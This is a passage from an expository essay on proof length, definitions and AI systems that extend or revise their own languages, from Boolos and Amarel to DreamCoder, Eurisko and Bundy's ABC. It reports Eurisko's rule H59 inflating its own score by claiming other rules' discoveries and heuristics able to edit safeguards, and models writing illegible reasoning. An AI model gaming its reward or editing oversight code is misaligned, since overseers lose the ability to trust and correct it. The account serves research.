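Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that we can remove the lemmas from any first-order proof, so lemmas, like definitions, never make anything new provable. But removing them can lengthen a proof far more than in the tower example. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found series of theorems whose proofs are short with lemmas but grow like a stack of exponents without them. A stack of two 2s, 2², is 4, a stack of three is 16, a stack of four is 65,536, and a stack of five is a number with 19,729 digits.

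### Gödel's claim about stronger systems

Definitions and lemmas leave the logic unchanged. In 1936 Gödel considered how strengthening the logic affects the length of proofs. First-order arithmetic has variables only for numbers, second-order arithmetic also has variables for collections of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for collections of those collections, and so on. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) states Gödel's claim in modern terms. For any function g that a program can compute, however fast it grows, each order has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in that order has more than g(l) steps, where l is the number of steps in the theorem's shortest proof one order up.

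Gödel published no proof, and it took others almost sixty years to supply one. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the claim for length measured in symbols. But Gödel had counted steps, and one step can contain an enormous formula. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* recounts that Rohit Parikh proved in 1973 that second-order arithmetic has shorter proofs in this sense than first-order arithmetic, and that Jan Krajíček extended the result to all orders in 1989. Both used an unusual version of arithmetic in which addition and multiplication are relations, not functions. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for the usual version. He showed that some infinite families of theorems have proofs of at most k steps in the higher order, for a fixed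 k, but no such bound in the lower one.

We can see where the saving in symbols comes from by looking at consistency again. Consider the sentence that no proof in PA with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA can prove this for each particular n, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least about n^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed positive number. If n is an exponential tower of a hundred 2s, the sentence is short, but its shortest proof in PA is too long to write out. Second-order arithmetic can prove Con(PA) once, and the sentence then follows for any n in a line or two.

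However, adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives the same saving without new vocabulary, so Gödel's theorem mainly shows the value of stronger assumptions. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's "Abbreviating Proofs by Adding New Axioms" is about this kind of saving.

*Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) mentions a stronger example of new vocabulary shortening proofs. The theory ACA₀ extends PA with variables for collections of numbers and axioms about them. This extension is conservative, meaning that ACA₀ proves no sentences about numbers that PA can't prove. Yet some sentences that PA can prove have vastly shorter proofs in ACA₀. Unlike Downₙ, the new variables are not abbreviations that we could unfold.

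### Boolos's curious inference

In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example that anyone can follow. It has five premises, in which "+ 1" stands for a symbol meaning "the next number" and "+ 2" for that symbol used twice:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
4. D(1).
5. ∀x (D(x) → D(x + 1)).

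The conclusion, D(f(5, 5)), seems obvious. D holds of 1, and if it holds of a number, it holds of the next, so it must hold of f(5, 5), whatever that number is.

Nobody could ever write out a first-order derivation, because f(5, 5) is so large. The premises imply that f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ and f(3, x) is an exponential tower of x 2s. Then f(4, 3) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger still. Ketland explains, in a message to other users of a proof checker, that a first-order derivation has to reduce f(5, 5) to 1 followed by the right number of "+ 1"s. Boolos estimated that any derivation in a standard first-order system would have at least f(4, 4) symbols.

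In second-order logic the proof takes less than a page. We define N as the collection of things that belong to every collection that contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. We then show that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are, so f(5, 5) is in N. The things that have D form one of the collections used to define N, so f(5, 5) has D. We never have to compute f(5, 5). We could prove in the same way that water reaches the bottom of a tower of any finite height, without a separate lemma for each distance.

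*Boolos Curious Inference* presents a version of the proof in fourteen lemmas, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verifies each one quickly. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) got programs to find the proof automatically, but only after people suggested one or two shorthand definitions. The stronger logic made a short proof possible, and the definitions made it easier to find.

A mind can use the shorter proof without leaving first-order logic. As Ketland notes, we can also understand N in terms of sets, and the same argument works in a first-order theory of sets. A designer who chose set theory or Lean's logic as a base language would have the shorter proof available from the start. Boolos's example does rule out a base language that can express the conclusion but can't refer to collections.

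Less exotic cases have the same problem. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them must share a house. Ketland proves this in a few lines using numbers, sets and functions, but estimates that a first-order proof without these concepts would probably need more than 100 million symbols. An automatic prover on Ketland's computer took 21 minutes on a version with 7 houses instead of 99.

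### Missionaries and cannibals

A short proof helps a system only if the system can find it. In 1968, the computer scientist Saul Amarel showed in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* how much the choice of language affects a search. His example was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber, on either bank or in the boat.

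Amarel's first formal language has a name for each person and records whether that person is on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat. There are 992 arrangements with at most two people in the boat, including unsafe ones. Amarel then proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too. The program can therefore treat each crossing as one move and ignore the arrangements with people in the boat, which leaves 128.

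The next language drops the names and records only how many missionaries and how many cannibals are on the left bank, and whether the boat is there. With N of each, there are 2(N + 1)² states, or 32 for the original puzzle. Amarel also noticed that reversing any solution and exchanging the banks gives another solution, so a program needs to search only half as deep.

Finally, Amarel plotted the states on a grid and saw that the safe ones form a Z. In a safe state, either all the missionaries are on one bank, or each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Moving along a line of the Z is easy, but getting from one line to another is hard. Amarel defined "macro-moves", each a ready-made series of crossings from one important point to the next. If the boat holds k people, a search using macro-moves needs to consider at most 5 + k states, however many people have to cross.

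| What the language describes | 3 of each, boat for 2 | 1,000 of each, boat for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which bank each named person is on | 128 | a number with 603 digits |
| How many of each are on the left bank | 32 | 2,004,002 |
| Important points linked by macro-moves | at most 7 | at most 9 |

The change from names to numbers helps because it makes the language less expressive, so that it can no longer describe which missionary is where. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) treats reduced expressiveness as a goal in itself, and considers how to construct a special-purpose language that may express less than the language it is built on. The macro-moves, by contrast, are definitions, since we can replace each of them with a series of crossings. Amarel compares them to well-chosen lemmas.

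But Amarel made these discoveries, not a program. John McCarthy pointed out in *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) that the main question was how a program could get from the puzzle's English statement to the counting representation.

### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that did some of this for itself. DreamCoder received small programming problems, such as sorting a list, with a few examples of the right output for each. It repeated a cycle of three phases:

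1. While "awake", it searched for programs that solved the problems, and tried the most probable ones first.
2. In the first phase of "sleep", it looked for patterns that its successful programs shared and added them to its language as new routines.
3. In the second phase, it made up problems with the enlarged language, solved them, and trained a neural network to guess which routines a problem would need.

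DreamCoder added a new routine only if doing so shortened the total code, counting the routine's definition. Suppose a fragment of 10 symbols occurs in six programs. Defining it once takes about 11 symbols, including its name, and each use then takes one, so the total falls from 60 symbols to about 17. Defining a fragment that occurs only once would increase the total. DreamCoder also rewrote its programs in equivalent forms to find patterns that weren't visible in the originals. Given one program that doubled each number in a list and another that subtracted 1 from each, it extracted a general routine for applying an operation to every item.

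In one run, DreamCoder learned to pick out items that pass a test, then used that to find the largest number in a list, then the nth largest, and then to sort the list. With these routines, the sorting program needed five calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. The same program needed 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

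Given ten minutes for each of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. DreamCoder also learned 93 per cent of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities after inventing the basic operations on vectors. Versions that couldn't add routines or that simply saved whole solutions did worse.

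DreamCoder did all this on top of a fixed language that was already universal, so it never became able to express anything new. Its results are good evidence that a working language should grow with experience, but not that the base language should change. Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*, describe a similar result for Peano, a system that learned school mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, but Peano made steady progress once it could turn parts of its past solutions into reusable steps.

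### Libraries that AI systems wrote in 2026

Since then, researchers have used large language models to build libraries for Lean, whose kernel stays fixed. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the wake-sleep cycle to lemmas. The system tries to prove training theorems and breaks the hard ones into smaller claims. It then groups similar claims and prompts a language model for a general lemma to cover each group. It keeps fewer than 100 lemmas and discards those it uses least.

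After training on 100 problems about inequalities, DreamProver solved 104 of 154 new ones, compared with 55 for the same language model without a library of lemmas. The proofs used 35 of the library's 41 lemmas, whereas a similar earlier system, LEGO-Prover, turned out to have hardly reused its lemmas. But DreamProver's gain comes from lemmas, and a system could store all of them without adding any words to its language.

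In *VeriBase*, a system for proving that programs are correct, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents solve thousands of small programming tasks in Lean, then generalise their functions and the theorems about them. For example, a function that inserted a number into a list according to its last digit became one that could insert anything according to any property. The general library contained 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems, and cost about $431 to build. Across three sets of new tasks and three language models, it raised the average success rate from 63 to 73 per cent.

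In a further test on 100 tasks, the team took parts of a larger library away:

| Library | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Theorems only | 74 |
| Definitions only | 75 |
| Both | 85 |

With only 100 tasks, a difference of five or six could be luck, but the advantage of the full library over none is probably real. The comparison also puts theorems at a slight disadvantage, because without the definitions the team could keep only 1,399 of the 3,898 theorems. The rest are about functions that no longer existed. This is a practical reason to add new vocabulary, since many useful lemmas are about things that previously had no name.

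Libraries built from 100, 500 and 4,191 tasks solved progressively more problems, but the gains shrank, and most of the gain in speed had come by 500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system had by then covered the common operations on lists, text and numbers. We would expect this if the value of new words in one narrow field is finite, though it is little evidence about mathematics as a whole.

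### Systems that invent concepts

DreamCoder and VeriBase find their new words in solutions they already have. Mathematicians also invent concepts to attack problems they can't yet solve. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) distinguishes concepts that help a thinker ignore unpromising moves in a fixed language from concepts that add new moves. Its example of the second kind is Euler's solution to the Königsberg puzzle, which asks whether a walk can cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Trying all 5,040 orders of the bridges one by one is tedious. Euler instead counted the bridges at each of the city's four areas of land. A walker who enters an area must also leave it, except at the start and end of the walk, so at most two areas can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did, so the walk was impossible.

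This argument required a new language, as the essay claims, only if the old one could do no more than list routes. A language that can already describe bridges and the land they touch can define "has an odd number of bridges" for a city with seven bridges, so Euler's achievement was to see that this property was worth defining.

A program that invents concepts therefore needs a way to judge which ones are worth keeping. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that forms definitions and conjectures, and uses a language model to write and improve its own measures of how interesting they are. In elementary number theory and finite fields, these measures led to significantly more discoveries than measures people had fixed in advance. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) sets a more specific test, in which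 several AI agents must rediscover the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape and that mathematicians have known for centuries. The agents must come up with two definitions of it and relate them.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) lists what a fully autonomous discoverer would need, including an "open-ended mathematical language" and the ability to propose new definitions. It suggests that such a system could value a new theorem by how much it compresses existing proofs, much as DreamCoder valued routines. These requirements all seem compatible with a fixed base like Lean's, if the system can add definitions without limit.

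### What new words cost

Each new word gives a search more to choose from. This is a bigger drawback than storage, since a useful definition saves more space than it takes up. According to Ellis and colleagues, the difficulty of a search is roughly b^d, where b is the number of plausible choices at each step and d is the number of steps. With 10 routines, a program of 32 calls is one of about 10³² candidates. If 20 new routines shorten it to five calls, the number of candidates falls to 30⁵, or about 24 million. But a problem that already had a five-call solution gets harder, because its candidates increase from 10⁵ to 30⁵, which is 243 times as many. DreamCoder's neural network exists largely to limit this increase by ruling out routines that are unlikely to help.

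A badly organised library can be worse than none. When DreamProver ran without repeated refinement or the step that groups similar claims, its library became so large that useful lemmas were hard to find, and it solved 53 problems, two fewer than with no library. Similarly, VeriBase solved 65 tasks when it kept 17,145 definitions and theorems without merging or filtering them, and 85 when it kept 5,940. So a system that adds words also has to merge and delete them. Deleting a lemma is simple, because its proof can be copied into the old proofs that used it, but deleting a word means rewriting every sentence that contains it. For a word like Down₄₀, that could undo the whole saving in length.

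New language can also become hard for others to understand. The clearest evidence comes from neural networks that reason in text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through rewards for correct answers in a set format. It was not rewarded for readability, and it began to mix languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the next version, R1, for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly reduced performance.

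In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Yihao Li and colleagues found that forcing a model that mixed Chinese and English to use one language lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 models and found that many wrote reasoning that neither people nor other AI systems could follow, then gave clear answers. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent when the models could use only the readable parts of their reasoning. But when a model tried the same question several times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right than its more readable ones.

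This evidence shows that training only for correct answers can push a system away from ordinary language. It is weaker evidence that the new way of writing is better, because forcing a model to write in a way it did not learn may hurt its performance regardless of which style is better. A symbolic system that defines each word it adds has an advantage over these models, because readers can look the words up.

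## Programs that changed their own representations

DreamCoder added words to its language without changing the old ones. A few programs have gone further and rewritten the format of their knowledge, the number of arguments a predicate takes, or the rules they use to evaluate their own ideas, though all of them kept some underlying part fixed.

### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford in 1976, eight years before he started Cyc. The program invented mathematical concepts and looked for patterns among them. It began with about 100 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Within a couple of hours it had defined about 300 new concepts, about half of which mathematicians already knew.

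AM stored each concept as a frame, as early versions of Cyc later did. One slot held the concept's definition, a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" in this program, treat the result as the definition of a new concept, and search for examples.

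It reached numbers in much the same way. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal, which compares their first items and then applies itself to what remains of each list. Leaving out the comparison of first items gives a new test:

Equal(x, y): both lists are empty, or neither is, first(x) = first(y) and Equal(rest(x), rest(y))

SameSize(x, y): both lists are empty, or neither is and SameSize(rest(x), rest(y))

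Any two lists of the same length pass the second test. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how a heuristic called CANONIZE then searched for a standard form that would make lists of the same length equal, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T. The lists (a, b, c) and (c, a, a) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers". AM went on to define addition and multiplication, identify the prime numbers, restrict addition to primes and arrive at Goldbach's conjecture.

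McDermott's advice about names applies to this story. Haase points out that AM had only found some lists with an interesting property, and that it was Lenat who connected them with numbers.

### Why AM worked and why it stalled

AM's discoveries became less interesting as it ran. Lenat at first thought that it had run short of heuristics, because rules that suited sets were less useful for numbers and AM could not invent better ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed both its success and its failure to the language AM used.

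Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) argues that AM was making small changes to short Lisp programs, with little information about what they meant. This worked because Lisp has close ties to mathematics and can define many common mathematical functions in a line or two. When useful concepts are short expressions, even an almost blind search often finds them. As AM built new concepts on old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to the longer definitions rarely produced anything useful.

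On this account, Lisp could still express AM's latest concepts, but only at length. AM needed new basic terms that would make those expressions short again, as Down₄₀ did for a distance in a tower.

Haase gives a different reason, which is that a discovery program has to be able to form new concepts from the ones it has already formed. A program with 100 concepts and one way of combining two of them can form 10,000 combinations, but if it can't combine the results in turn, it will then have nothing left to do. AM used CANONIZE only once, to get from lists to numbers. The heuristic could recognise only a few simple differences between lists, such as a different order or an extra item, and a list of Ts had too little structure for it to work on again.

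Haase's own program, Cyrano, represented the number five as the class of all lists with five items. It could treat this class like any other concept and might later group such classes together. Haase expected this to lead to further discoveries, such as arithmetic with remainders, but Cyrano had not yet made them.

It is hard to choose between these explanations, because outsiders could not tell exactly what AM had done. Ritchie and Hanna's paper *AM* (1984) used the system as an example of an impressive program with obscure techniques. Lenat accepted part of the criticism. Some rules he had listed separately were combined in the code, and if each combined rule counts as one, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success as a demonstration but a failure of method, because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out why it had succeeded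 and failed. One such study could have given AM a new vocabulary but no new heuristics, to see whether its rate of discovery recovered.

### Eurisko

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, came close to being that study. He conceived it in 1976 to supply the heuristics that AM lacked. Each heuristic would be a frame, like a mathematical concept, so heuristics could examine and edit other heuristics.

At first, each heuristic had two main slots, IF and THEN, and many of these held more than a page of Lisp. When Eurisko changed something in code that long, the new rule was almost always useless or worse. Over six years, Lenat and later Eurisko itself divided the code among dozens of narrower slots. For example, many rules ended by printing a message, so Lenat created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the messages there. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same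 editing operations began to produce useful heuristics.

This supports the second explanation of AM's decline, because a change in vocabulary made the same kinds of edit work much better. But Lenat was also changing other parts of the program during those years, so it was not a controlled experiment.

Eurisko could also add slots by itself, because every slot had a frame that described it. For example, the frame for the slot IsA recorded that its inverse was Examples, so whenever Eurisko listed the energy gun as a weapon, it also listed it among the examples of weapons. One heuristic was to split any slot that had three times as many entries as the average. When Eurisko worked on circuit design, the slot Parts came to hold dozens or hundreds of entries for a single device, so Eurisko replaced it with more specific slots, such as Gates and DopedRegions (areas of silicon with added impurities).

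A slot is in effect a two-place predicate, so we can define the old word with the new ones:

Parts(d, p) ↔ Gates(d, p) ∨ DopedRegions(d, p) ∨ Wires(d, p) ∨ …

Every old record can therefore still be translated. The new slots gave Eurisko's heuristics something more specific to refer to, but they did not let Eurisko express anything it couldn't before, because it based the split on format differences it could already detect.

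In one stretch of about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered another thousand concepts and found 200 of them interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that people had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

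The deeper layers changed much less. Lenat had stored Eurisko's control procedure as a set of concepts so that the program could improve it, but its attempts always caused bugs. Eurisko also learned to damage the Lisp system it ran in. It identified which Lisp objects are "atoms", those not built from smaller parts, and began to overwrite information that Lisp kept with them. Lenat found this hard to stop once Eurisko could do it.

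Smaller edits could fail too, but Eurisko sometimes learned from the failures. It once tried to generalise a heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in the quick test for whether the rule might be relevant. The new rule passed this test much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several candidate rules against repeating the mistake, of which it kept two. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, and the other was a variant of a rule against making the quick test more general.

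### Winning a war game

Eurisko is best known for winning a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits, and the rules filled more than 100 pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, including weapons, armour and types of damage. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for the next designs.

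Most players in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left 81 against 15. It also had one tiny ship that no ordinary enemy could hit, and this ship could keep a battle going alone while the rest of the fleet made repairs. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with fast, unarmoured ships.

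Eurisko's discoveries were mostly loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand, but he looked through Eurisko's results after every 12 hours or so of running, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with about 40 per cent. The tournaments are good evidence that Eurisko could learn new heuristics, but weaker evidence that it could build a language for a new subject, because Lenat supplied most of the vocabulary.

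### A rule that took credit for other rules' work

Eurisko scored the worth of each heuristic, up to about 1,000. H59, an early heuristic it created, quickly reached 999. Lenat investigated and found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers after another rule had produced a highly rated conjecture.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally blocked them from editing a small part of the code. Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic the machine had invented, on the grounds that they were all terrible, but by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

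Kaarel expects that the procedures for reviewing changes will need to stay editable in the long run. H59 shows the danger of letting everything under review edit those procedures. A new word can cause the same trouble as a new rule if a program can redefine the terms in which it measures success. Lenat's protected code was a practical solution for a small program, but it did not resolve how a system might safely improve the protected code too.

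Lenat turned to Cyc in 1984, so Eurisko's history doesn't show how far its growing set of slots could have taken it.

### 3-Lisp

Eurisko's attempts to edit its own control procedure were not based on a theory. Brian Cantwell Smith, whose thesis also stated the knowledge representation hypothesis, designed a theory-based language called 3-Lisp. Smith (1982) explains in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* that a program normally has no access to the state of the interpreter that runs it. For example, it can't access the values the interpreter has stored for its variables, or information about what the interpreter will do with the result of the current step. 3-Lisp contains a description of its own interpreter, written in 3-Lisp and connected to the real interpreter.

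A 3-Lisp program can define procedures that run as part of the program's interpreter. Such a procedure receives, as data, an expression the interpreter hasn't processed yet, the current values of the variables, and a function that represents the rest of the computation. It can change any of these before the program continues. For example, *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) uses such a procedure to define a command that stops a calculation partway and immediately returns an answer.

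The interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it needs another interpreter to run it, and so on, in principle forming an infinite tower of interpreters. In practice, almost all levels run the same standard code, so a computer has to work through only the few levels where a program has changed something.

Smith decided in advance what the expressions stand for. The standard interpreter simplifies each expression without changing what it refers to. For example, it turns (+ 2 2) into 4, which stands for the same number. The language also has about 35 primitive operations, and the interpreter's description of itself omits some details, such as how it detects errors and reclaims unused memory. A program can therefore add new ways of processing expressions while the basic account of their meaning stays as Smith wrote it.

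Smith did not consider 3-Lisp fully reflective. A 3-Lisp program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but it cannot assert that x is 3. It can alter its interpreter, but unlike a program that reasons in logic, it cannot state why the alteration would be an improvement.

### When "mother" needs another argument

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, has argued for two decades that logical reasoning programs need to revise their languages. In *Representation as a Fluent* (2006), he and Fiona McNeill proposed treating a program's representation as a fluent, the AI planning term for something that can change over time, such as the position of a block. The machine itself would control changes to both the syntax and the semantics of its representation.

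Their example is the word "mother". A designer might begin with a function, because everyone seems to have exactly one mother. With invented names, a program's records might then change like this:

mother(ann) = beth

Mother(ann, beth)

Mother(ann, beth, birth)

Suppose Ann has a birth mother, Beth, and an adoptive mother, Carol. If the program stores both mother(ann) = beth and mother(ann) = carol, it will infer that Beth and Carol are the same person, because a function has only one value. Making Mother a relation removes this error, since a relation can link Ann to both women. But the program still can't record which of them gave birth to her, so the relation needs a third argument for the type of mother.

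The program could not have fixed this by adding a belief in its original language. That language treated "mother" as a function, which guaranteed that Ann had exactly one mother, so the program had to change the grammar.

Bundy's *Automating Signature Evolution in Logical Theories* gives reasons for such changes that do not depend on mathematics being endless. A problem may be easy in one representation and hard in another, and a long-running program will meet new conditions and take on new goals. Programs also have to deal with other programs whose designers chose different vocabularies. People could avoid this mismatch by imposing one standard, but Bundy considers it impractical to align every pair of vocabularies by hand when the programs are numerous, varied and constantly changing.

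McNeill and Bundy built the Ontology Repair System (ORS) to solve this last problem. It made plans that relied on services from other programs. When one of them unexpectedly rejected a request, ORS queried it and looked for a mismatch between their languages. If ORS represented a payment as Pay(ors, 200) and the other program expected Pay(ors, 200, euros), ORS could add the missing argument to its own predicate. It could also split one predicate into two, merge two into one, or reorder the arguments.

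The hard part of such a repair is deciding what to do with the old records. If Pay gains an argument for the currency, ORS has to determine which currency each earlier payment was in, and its memory may not contain that information. The same problem arose when On gained an argument for the day.

The designers of ORS evaluated it by testing whether it could reproduce repairs people had made by hand to existing collections of knowledge. Bundy calls the evaluation successful but says a lack of examples hampered it. The designers found few cases with versions from both before and after a repair, and few records of what had been wrong or how anyone had found the fault.

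### Repairing theories in physics

Historians have documented changes of theory in physics much better, so Bundy turned to physics for a later system, GALILEO. It compares a predictive theory with a description of observations. When the two conflict, it looks for a ready-made repair plan that fits.

One plan, "Where's my stuff?", applies when a quantity differs from the value the theory predicts. Bundy's examples include a bouncing ball. Suppose we drop a 1-kilogram ball from a height of 1 metre. It starts with about 10 joules of energy. At the instant when it is squashed against the floor, it is neither moving nor above the ground, so an observer who counts only motion and height finds no energy. The theory still predicts about 10 joules, because energy is conserved.

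GALILEO splits the word "energy" into three:

invisible energy = total energy − visible energy

In the predictions, "energy" becomes "total energy", with a value of 10. In the observations, it becomes "visible energy", with a value of 0. The invisible part is then 10, which physicists would recognise as elastic energy stored in the squashed ball. Each theory keeps its old claims under a new name, and the two no longer contradict each other.

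Bundy describes a proof that this kind of repair is minimal, using an extended notion of conservative extension. Apart from renaming, neither theory on its own gains new theorems in its old vocabulary. The two theories combined must change, because they contradicted each other before the repair and so together implied every sentence.

A repair may remove a contradiction and still be wrong. GALILEO applies the same plan to the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The invisible "stuff" in this case is another planet. Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed such a planet but never found it. Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with a new theory of space, time and gravity, which changed the language far more than splitting one word does.

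GALILEO's two plans produce rival theories of how spiral galaxies rotate. "Where's my stuff?" adds dark matter, while the other plan modifies the law of gravity by adding an argument to something that was supposed to be constant. The system had no way to choose between them. People had already written out its cases as small logical theories, and Bundy's team had designed its plans from the history of physics, so it reconstructed old changes of language and did not have to discover that a change was needed.

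### The ABC system

A more general successor, ABC, combines changes of belief with changes of language. Bundy and Li (2023) describe it in *Representational change is integral to reasoning*. The name stands for abduction, belief revision and conceptual change. A user gives ABC a theory and two lists of observations, one of true sentences and one of false ones.

ABC looks for two kinds of fault. An incompatibility is a false observation that the theory implies, and an insufficiency is a true observation that it fails to imply. To repair an incompatibility, ABC breaks every proof of the false sentence at some step. To repair an insufficiency, it makes some failed proof go through. It has 11 operations for doing so:

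| Fault | Changes to beliefs | Changes to language |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility | delete an axiom; add a condition to a rule | rename a predicate in one axiom; add an argument to a predicate; change a constant |
| Insufficiency | add a fact; add a rule; remove a condition from a rule | replace a predicate with the one the proof needs; remove an argument; merge two constants or put a variable in place of one |

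One of Bundy and Li's examples is a standard puzzle about a penguin named Tweety. A small version of the theory has two facts and three rules, in which x stands for anything:

Penguin(tweety)

Bird(polly)

Penguin(x) → Bird(x)

Bird(x) → Fly(x)

Bird(x) → Feathered(x)

The user reports that Polly flies and that Tweety has feathers but doesn't fly. The theory wrongly predicts that Tweety flies, because it implies that Tweety is a bird and that all birds fly. ABC could delete the rule that birds fly, but then the theory would no longer predict that Polly does. If it deleted the rule that penguins are birds, the theory would no longer predict that Tweety has feathers.

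Instead, ABC can add an argument to Bird:

Penguin(tweety)

Bird(polly, normal)

Penguin(x) → Bird(x, abnormal)

Bird(x, normal) → Fly(x)

Bird(x, y) → Feathered(x)

Tweety is now an abnormal bird, so the rule about flying does not apply. The rule about feathers has a variable for the type of bird, so it covers both types. The repaired theory makes all three predictions correctly, and we can recover the old word by defining a bird as anything that is a bird of some type.

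ABC can also fix the theory by renaming Bird in the rule about flying, so that flying birds and other birds have separate predicates. The theory then needs two copies of the rule about feathers. Bundy and Li regard this as a disadvantage, and each additional rule about birds in general would add to the duplication.

ABC usually finds many repairs. To narrow the search, it groups repairs that do not interfere with each other and prefers groups that have few repairs and leave few faults. In another example, a theory implies that European swans are white, but it includes a black swan called Bruce. ABC finds 39 ways to repair the theory. Bundy and Li prefer one that separates two meanings of "European", because Bruce might live in a German zoo without belonging to a European variety of swan. But ABC labels the two meanings only "normal" and "abnormal", and people have to work out what the labels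 mean.

An insufficiency can also come from language alone. In one case, engineers combined records of a computer network from several sources. One source used the predicate "microservice" and another used "ms" for the same thing, so a rule that used one predicate never applied to facts that used the other. After ABC merged the two predicates, the theory could predict a failure that it had missed.

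How such a program changes its language depends on the lists of observations it is given. A student project used the same language-changing operations in reverse. It treated correct arithmetic as the faulty theory and a pupil's wrong answers as the observations, then "repaired" the arithmetic until it produced those answers. This helps a teacher diagnose the pupil's mistake. It also shows that such a program moves towards whatever standard people give it and has no independent standard for what makes a language better.

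### The changing meaning of "polyhedron"

Bundy and Li take their main example of human language change from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics. His book *Proofs and Refutations* follows an imaginary class as it discusses a formula of Euler's about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2

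A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave what looked like a proof. He removed one face, stretched the rest flat, divided it into triangles, and took the triangles away one by one.

The students then think of a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One reply is to change the definition of a polyhedron from a solid to a surface. The hollow cube then counts as two polyhedra, one inside the other, and the formula holds for each.

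Another counterexample is a star-shaped solid whose 12 faces are five-pointed stars that pass through each other. It has 12 corners and 30 edges, so the formula gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. The class can exclude the solid by requiring that the edges of a face meet only at corners, or keep it by counting the visible triangles as its faces. Counted that way, it has 32 corners, 90 edges and 60 faces, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

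Euler and Cauchy had never needed to decide such questions, because they had generalised from familiar shapes. So even in mathematics, where people expect words to have exact meanings, a proof can reveal that a central term was vague. A designer who writes down an exact definition at the start doesn't avoid this problem, because the definition may turn out to be unhelpful.

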